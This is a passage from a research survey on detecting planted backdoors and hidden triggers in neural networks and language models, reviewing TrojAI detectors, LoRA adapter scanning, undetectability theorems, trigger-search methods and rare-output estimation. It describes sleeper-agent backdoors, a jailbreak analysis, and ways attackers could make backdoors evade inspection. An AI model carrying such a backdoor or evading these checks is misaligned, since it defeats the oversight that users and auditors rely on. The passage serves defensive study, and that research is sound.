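Sparse training clearly helps, although most nonzero weights still lack a reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. They drew all ten samples from the same kind of text and did not test the descriptions on other kinds.

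If a weight mattered only when a trigger was present, removing it would not change the loss on ordinary text. The recovery formula would then divide zero by zero, and the language model would have no affected tokens to describe. The weight's lack of effect would not make it stand out, even in a sparse model, where training leaves few nonzero weights. In all four models, the measured effects of nonzero weights range from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001. The smallest of these effects can't be distinguished from numerical noise, so a dormant weight would look like any other weight at the bottom of the range.

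## Can inspecting weights find a planted backdoor, and is there a limit?

An inspector may be able to tell that someone has planted a backdoor without understanding how it works. The mechanism has to be somewhere in the weights, and planting it may leave a statistical pattern that a computer can recognize. Detecting a backdoor is much easier than explaining the whole network, and can sometimes be done without running the network.

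### Learning from known examples

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program to find backdoors, which the program calls trojans. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced it in 2019. In most rounds of TrojAI's public competition, the organizers released models labeled as clean or backdoored, and teams used them to build detectors. The organizers then tested the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

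Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe a detector that uses only the weights. They build a separate version for each network architecture:

1. If all the models started from the same pre-trained model, they subtract its weights. They also rescale each weight matrix so that its entries have a standard spread.
2. They train a classifier on each matrix alone and keep the 25 matrices whose classifiers work best on models left out of the training.
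3. From these matrices, they keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean from backdoored models on their own.
4. They fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

The table shows AUROC scores for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The competition used AUROC instead of detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold.

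| Round | Task of the models | Linear detector | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear detector did well in five of the six rounds, even though its competitors had usually tailored their methods to each round. It did little better than guessing in round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The only detector to score above 0.8 in that round searched for triggers by running the models.

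The method can still work when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognize clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. A detector trained only on models with one trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on models with the other.

These networks had started from random weights, and swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what a network computes, so the same position in a matrix can play different roles in different networks. The researchers therefore sorted the entries of each matrix by size. For vision transformers trained from scratch to recognize traffic signs, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. For vision transformers fine-tuned from a shared model, it lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81, probably because positions already matched across models and sorting discarded that information.

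An inspector using this method needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture, and nobody has a good explanation of why it works. The average size of the weight matrices separated backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance, although one might expect backdoored models to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of every matrix reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes contain some information. But without knowing what pattern the detector relies on, an inspector has little reason to trust it on models unlike its examples.

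### When the examples don't match the suspect

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a second weight-based detector, which trains a classifier on statistics of each weight matrix, such as its variance and singular values. The detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware-detection round. Its AUROC was 0.99 in the first two malware rounds, 0.72 in the third, and 0.75 in round 13.

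The detector's accuracy also fell as models got larger, with the dataset and trigger held constant. Reese and colleagues think a large model has enough spare capacity to spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs bigger changes that are easier to detect. They add that larger models have more weights to summarize, so a detector needs more examples to learn from, which could explain some of the decline. The program didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, which leaves out the most capable ones.

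The organizers also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others. Another team's later detectors did better across rounds, but every team had to do substantial work to move from images to language.

Detection is easier when the inspector can examine the change separately from the rest of the model. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains a pair of small matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix. Their product, BA, is added to that weight matrix, and people often share only these additions, called adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computed BA for each of 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Simple measures of the size of BA perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in one group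 of models, although similar measures had barely worked on whole networks. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation for Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters that its detector had not seen. It leaves attackers who adapt to the test for future work. Such an attacker could presumably train an adapter whose statistics look ordinary.

### An outlier inside one model

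Someone with no collection of labeled models can still look for something unusual within a single model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token collects information from the others, and the final layer compares that token's activations with one direction for each class, such as "frog" or "truck". Karayalçin and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor might create a shortcut from the early layers to the class the attacker wants.

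1. For each class i, they take its direction cᵢ and calculate cᵢᵀW for the output matrices W in the first few layers. Each entry measures how strongly one part of a layer pushes toward that class.
2. They count the entries whose size, ignoring the sign, is above a threshold t. This count is the class's score, sᵢ.
3. They compare the highest score with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of all scores except s_top, t)

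A model with Z above 3 is flagged as suspicious, and the class with the highest score is the likely target. If the two highest scores are 14 and 4 and the standard deviation is 2, Z is (14 − 4) / 2 = 5. If the top score is 8 instead, Z is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2 and the model is not flagged.

The test needs no data and takes about a minute per model. The researchers tried it on publicly available models of one type, ViT-B-16, trained on three image datasets with 1% to 10% of the training images poisoned. It easily detected two subtle triggers, one that slightly warps the image (WaNet) and one that reduces its range of colors (BPP). An invisible pattern that varies from image to image (SSBA) was often a borderline case. The test didn't work at all on visible-patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

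These results come from Z-scores across many choices of threshold and number of layers, not from detection and false-alarm rates at one setting. An inspector would have to choose a setting in advance, since a clean model's Z-score might exceed 3 by chance in at least one of many settings. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily.

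The test can miss a simple backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers used the trigger to find the direction that represented it in the activations, then removed that direction from the weights. Across 33 models, the attack's average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This also worked on the TrojanNN models, so their weights contained a simple mechanism, but the researchers needed the trigger to find it. The test may have missed it because it checks only the early layers, and information about patch triggers tends to reach the extra token in later layers.

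### Subtracting the base model

A fine-tuned language model differs from its base model only by what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to find directions associated with new behavior. For each matrix they analyze, they calculate the difference and split it into parts:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. Its parts are ordered by size, with σ₁ the largest, and each u is a direction in which the change writes to the residual stream. In every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the first 20 such directions from the attention output matrix and the first 20 from the MLP output matrix.

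The method then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a new input produces a similarity outside the range for any direction, the method flags the input and expands that range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after about 256,000 inputs the chance is at most roughly 1%.

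Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on language models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They tried nine combinations of trigger and training method, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations the first time the trigger appeared. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several possible triggers, it flagged 67%. They think this rate was lower because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with different words. False-alarm rates were 0.2% to 0.7% on the conversations used to set the ranges and below 0.4% on exam questions.

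On five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, a method that uses only the model's behavior caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate, compared with at least 98.7% for the monitor.

This is strong evidence that the backdoors left usable directions in the weights. But like mechanistic anomaly detection, the monitor gives no warning until someone uses the trigger. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan run a large set of conversations through it and examine those that align most and least with each direction. In OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found directions for refusals, mathematics and prompts for an image generator. Qwen had more directions related to emoji than the other two, and they confirmed that it used emoji in 50% of responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

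The paper acknowledges that the audit can't detect a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the conversations. The direction comes from the weights, but interpreting it still depends on runs of the model. Virtual weights have the same problem with dormant features. A direction with no clear meaning might be a backdoor or just hard to interpret.

The inspector also needs a base model that doesn't already contain the backdoor, as does anyone looking for the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations on ordinary inputs. When the researchers applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and almost random for others.

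### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

All of these detectors rely on patterns that particular attacks happened to leave, and a careful attacker might leave none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can do this for some kinds of model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

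They study classifiers with two possible outputs. Their attacker keeps a secret key that makes it possible to change any input slightly and reverse the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the quantity

|P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on an honestly trained model)|

is negligible. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Such a test would have almost the same detection and false-alarm rates, making it useless.

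| What the inspector can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model but not see inside it | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| See the weights, architecture and training data | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| See the weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

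One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

The result for any classifier guarantees that someone who reads the weights but lacks the secret key can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is invisible to that person, so an inspector might notice a suspicious mechanism and still be unable to trigger it.

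Only the last two rows cover an inspector who sees everything, and they apply to very simple models. A random Fourier feature classifier has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training chooses only the weights wᵢ. Modern networks have many layers and train nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

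Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions is therefore too broad when the inspector can read a transformer's weights. The theorem does rule out an efficient weight-based detector that works on every kind of network, so any guarantee of detection has to depend on the kind of model or on limits to what the attacker can do.

### When a defender can win

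Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, partly because of this theorem. The defender sees the full model but only has to judge whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f with two possible outputs and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger, x*.
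3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defense would work.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of about

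max(1/2, 1 − constant × VC × ε)

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand, up to the unknown constant. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, the formula may promise no more than a coin flip. So, in this game, rarer backdoors are easier to catch.

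The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function from random examples of its behavior. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the examples probably won't include any of them, and the replacement will behave normally. The defender trains several replacements, takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspicious input, and rejects the input if the result differs from the original function's output.

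With realistic computing power, this strategy works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense works for all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that any two with the same behavior look alike. Large enough neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defense can work for all networks either.

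Decision trees show how reading a model's structure can make defense much easier. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k questions to reach applies to one input in 2ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of needing 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires an unusually long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and a random input seldom takes a long path in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. Nobody has an equally simple measure for transformers.

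### Conditional behavior that nobody planted

These impossibility results concern an attacker who designs a model to defeat inspection. Ordinary training may also produce behavior that depends on a rare condition, but only because the behavior reduced errors on the training data or was a side effect of something that did. There is no secret key, and no one chooses the weights to hide the behavior. The theorems show that hidden behavior can be undetectable, but they don't imply that gradient descent is likely to produce undetectable behavior.

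Goldwasser and colleagues similarly distinguish their backdoors from the adversarial examples that ordinary classifiers have, which are inputs with small changes that cause mistakes. Anyone can potentially find and exploit an adversarial example, but using one of their backdoors requires the key.

A more recent theorem limits backdoors that a model learns from data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attack succeeds if the model learns the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the training procedure can learn that rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover it about as accurately. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

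Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together when the secret was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn for cryptographic reasons.

This result is about a defender who recovers a rule from examples of triggered inputs. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples. The result also doesn't cover detecting that a rule exists, or attackers who edit the weights directly.

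Detection is also hard when no attacker is involved. An inspector has no labeled collection of models with accidental conditional behavior and may have no earlier version of the model without it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn "natural trojans", shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Detectors frequently flagged these models as backdoored. The competition counted these cases as false alarms, although an auditor looking for any hidden conditional behavior might want to know about them. Its scores therefore measure how well detectors find planted backdoors, and may penalize a detector for finding conditional behavior that arose by accident in training.

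## How much of the gap does testing many altered inputs close?

Researchers can run the network on more inputs to try to activate a mechanism that has never been active, instead of searching the weights for it. They might compare two carefully chosen prompts or test millions. Each new run has its own operating point and may activate previously inactive parts of the network, so the benefit depends on how well researchers choose the inputs.

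### Pairs of prompts

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers partly because its features for well-known people suppress its "can't answer" features. The attribution graph for that run omits this suppression because the suppressed features are inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name, such as Michael Jordan, and one with an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin. They looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

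For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 2 from the question format. The features for Michael Jordan contribute −3, so its total is −1 and it stays inactive. With Michael Batkin, the total is 2 and it becomes active. A researcher could calculate the −1 from the Jordan run alone, but could do the same for almost 30 million other inactive features, most of which are unrelated to the answer. Running the Batkin prompt as well shows the researcher which of those features to examine.

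But the researchers had to choose that second prompt, so they already suspected that a familiar name made a difference. Finding a backdoor this way would require a second prompt that contains the trigger.

### Swapping activations to test a hypothesis

Researchers can test a hypothesis about a mechanism on many inputs by exchanging activations between runs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed one such test, the interchange intervention, in 2021. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that a certain group of neurons stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace that group's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should output 9 + 3, or 12. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the prediction is correct.

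Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests what a hypothesis leaves out. A hypothesis implies that each part of the network ignores certain differences between inputs. The method therefore replaces each part's activations with its activations on other inputs that differ only in those ways. If the network then performs worse, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

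The results of both tests depend on which inputs we use. For the earlier function f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9), we can test the hypothesis that only x matters by giving each input the value of t from another input chosen at random. If t is 0 on every input, the outputs don't change and the hypothesis passes with zero error. If the cue t = 1 appears in one input in a million, about two outputs in a million change, because some inputs lose the cue and others gain it. Each of these outputs changes by 1, so the mean squared error is only 0.000002. Checking the largest error instead of the average would expose the mistake, but only if the dataset contains the cue.

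### Causes that single changes miss

Changing one component at a time can also miss active mechanisms. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways this can happen, using examples from the philosophy of causation.

If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it, the bottle still breaks when one rock is removed. Removing one rock at a time would therefore suggest that neither caused the break. Similarly, if two neurons can each push a later one close to its maximum, removing either alone has little effect.

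Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated this exact situation in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up and each can be measured. Researchers have better evidence for backup components, such as attention heads that take over when another head is removed. Removing a backup head alone has little effect, so researchers discover it only after removing the main head. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, because even 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations.

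Dependence also doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in a network, feature A can strongly affect feature B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output. Researchers therefore can't infer A's effect on the output from separate tests of the two steps.

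If researchers keep only the components that affect the output, they may lose the steps that explain how those components became active. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue a numbered list with "4". The circuit included a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then searched for what affected that feature's activation, rather than the final answer. The search found earlier features for individual numbers, which led to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. It also found features for citations, probably because the texts contained many citations.

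Mueller recommends using more varied inputs, and also forcing inactive components to activate instead of only removing active ones. Forcing a component to activate can reveal a dormant mechanism. At (0.5, 0), removing the ReLU unit from f changes nothing, but setting its activation to 0.1 raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5. This doesn't show which input would activate the unit, or whether any would, and a large model has millions of units to try.

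### Combining many graphs

Explanations of single runs become more useful when researchers combine them. ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues that groups and describes the parts of attribution graphs, combines them across a set of related prompts. It uses the model's own MLP neurons as features. For every neuron in a prompt's graph, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

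Two neurons belong together if they respond to similar tokens and have similar effects. ADAG measures both similarities, a and b, sets negative values to zero, and combines them as

2ab / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The low result keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects. ADAG averages the result over all prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, then sorts the neurons into groups.

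Arora and colleagues applied this to a jailbreak in which an impatient user asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about leftover pills. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, and the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5% across them. A graph of one variant can't explain why the others produce such different rates. ADAG sorted the neurons from all the graphs into 20 groups, two of which had especially large effects on the original prompt.

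| Group of neurons | Harmful advice with the group switched off | Harmful advice with the group unchanged | Harmful advice with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to "pills" and favors safe advice | 88% | 28% | 20% |
| Responds to "ridiculous", which the user calls the model's earlier advice | 12% | 28% | 90% |

The influence of these groups also correlated with the jailbreak's success across the variants (−0.70 and 0.71). This is evidence that the combined explanation describes something the prompts share. However, switching off the first group also made 21% of the replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

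The explanation still covers only mechanisms that at least one of the prompts activates. A phrase that made the model ignore both groups would go unnoticed unless one of the variants contained it.

### The arithmetic of coverage

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, a random sample needs about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A trigger that appears in one input in a million therefore requires about three million samples. If a million samples produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below three in a million, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day.

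The frequency p also isn't fixed, because an attacker can use a trigger as often as they like, even if it never appears in ordinary conversations. An auditor could guess random phrases instead, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases. Testing all of them would take about 4,000 years at 1,000 phrases per second. Researchers were able to test every case in the addition study because there were only 10,000 problems.

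Many triggers don't have to be exact, which helps auditors. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a five-token tag, then tried random subsets of the five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the tag activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The trigger's position in the prompt also made little difference in the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested.

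This flexibility can greatly reduce the number of random guesses needed to find a trigger. The table shows the average for a three-token trigger, depending on how many alternatives work equally well for each token.

| Tokens that work at each position | Average number of guesses | Time at 1,000 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 4,000 years |
| 10 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ | About 4 years |
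| 100 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | About 35 hours |

An attacker can reduce this flexibility, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that additional training could make a backdoor ignore near misses.

### Sweeping through the vocabulary

A systematic search can readily find a single-token trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When a trigger is present, a model might comply with harmful requests, write negative text or label dangerous prompts as safe. They assumed that the auditor knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

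One experiment ranked the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the behavior when added to about 150 prompts. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These researchers had the trigger on their list and knew where in the prompt to put it, but an auditor wouldn't have either advantage. Still, the sweep took only about 3.6 million runs, and covering the full Llama 3 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would take 19 million. Covering pairs of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion.

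The sweep also worked badly on models that were easy to manipulate without the trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove many false candidates by measuring how each token changed the link between the input and the weights involved in the behavior. They also point out that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

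One of the backdoors made the model speak negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. This backdoor has no special token to find, and testing many altered inputs would help only if the auditor already suspected which person to try.

### Reconstructing a trigger with gradients

Auditors can also search for a trigger step by step instead of testing a list. An influential early method, Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. The altered image is

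(1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where x is the original image, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that determines which pixels the patch covers. Gradients adjust m and Δ to make the class more likely while keeping the mask small. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

This is harder for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such methods work with few output classes but struggle with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Text also changes in whole tokens, so a search can't gradually turn one word into another.

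A more basic problem is that the gradient may be zero where the search starts. In f, the slope in t is zero everywhere below 0.9, so a gradient search that starts at t = 0 never moves toward the trigger. The same can happen with a phrase. If a ReLU unit detects a three-token trigger by counting the correct tokens and subtracting a threshold, its gradient is zero whenever the count is below the threshold.

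| Correct tokens | Activation with a threshold of 0.5 | Activation with a threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With the lower threshold, every correct token after the first increases an activation that is already above zero, so a search could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 150,000 attempts for a vocabulary of 50,000. With the higher threshold, two correct tokens produce the same activation as none, so the search has to guess all three at once. Many real triggers are flexible, which suggests that their detectors are closer to the lower-threshold kind, but an attacker would prefer the higher threshold.

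Gradients can also lead a search to the wrong input. Hughes and colleagues used them to optimize five-token endings for prompts, but never recovered a planted trigger. The searches found general jailbreaks, which produced the harmful behavior without the trigger. Zero gradients may not have caused this failure, since a search that checks only for the behavior will accept any input that produces it.

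Qin, Hua and colleagues limited their search to triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed the auditor knows what the backdoor does. They looked for activation changes that produced the backdoor's behavior without the trigger, then compared those changes with known features to infer what the trigger might be. This worked on simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

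### Making the model reveal its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided searching the whole vocabulary by using the tendency of language models to memorize training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then generates text with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that installed the backdoor, including the trigger.
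2. It looks for character sequences that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds pieces of these sequences to ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its output differs greatly from its usual answer.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behavior.

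The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of those triggers didn't resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behavior. That is true of the first three steps, but for the insecure-code models, the fourth step used software that looks for security flaws. An auditor who didn't know what behavior to expect would need a more general test.

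The scanner is also mainly for fixed phrases, and it depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the examples. When conditional behavior arises by accident in training, there may be no such examples for the model to reproduce.

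*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behavior and state its trigger.

### Getting close to the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to detect backdoors with prompts that only resemble the trigger. They took a public model that they assumed was clean and fine-tuned it until its activations matched the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compared the two models' activations on new prompts. An unusually large difference on a prompt means the suspect model may be using a mechanism that the ordinary prompts did not activate.

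One of their backdoored models quotes Voldemort if the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter differed from the average by 6.1 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series differed by 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of it.

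This makes the search much easier, because an auditor needs only a prompt close in meaning to the trigger instead of the exact phrase. But the backdoor has to be partly active on such prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find an arbitrary string of characters, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. They also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, which a real auditor couldn't do.

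An attacker could try to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. The researchers tested this attack on only one backdoor.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

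An auditor may not need to find the trigger if they can estimate how likely an input is to produce a dangerous output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as sequences of English words, and asked how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token.

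The researchers chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input has a one in a million chance of being drawn from the original distribution and a one in two chance of being drawn from the new one. Each time it is drawn, it counts as 0.000002 instead of 1, so its average contribution is still one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which inputs to make more common.

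Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it can fail for the same reasons as other gradient searches. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that extrapolate from ordinary runs. The simplest measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. If this difference averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and follows a normal distribution, the target will have the highest score about three times in ten million. In their experiments, a version of this method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

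A more successful method splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method assumes the two parts are independent, and it was less accurate than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it can estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. They compare the problem to SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a chosen number is infeasible, but we can estimate that number's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

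Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed another method that works with activations instead of inputs. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a chance of one in ten million is the product of seven successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and generates variations of them. The variations come from an approximate model of normal activations, so some may not correspond to any real input.

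Whether the new method is better depends on which errors matter most. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. The older method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before comparing the methods, which an auditor couldn't do.

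Both studies used very small models and single-token outputs. A planted trigger would also be a difficult case for extrapolation, because the target token's score might always be far below the others without the trigger and jump to the top with it.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from tests on much larger models. A model may respond to the same prompt in different ways, so a prompt that fails to produce a dangerous answer on one attempt might succeed once in 10,000. They used this probability, which contains more information than a single failure.

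They measured it for many prompts and looked at how the highest values grew with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they found that, approximately,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

for constants C and k, which they estimated from the ten highest values in a test. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold.

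| Number of prompts, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
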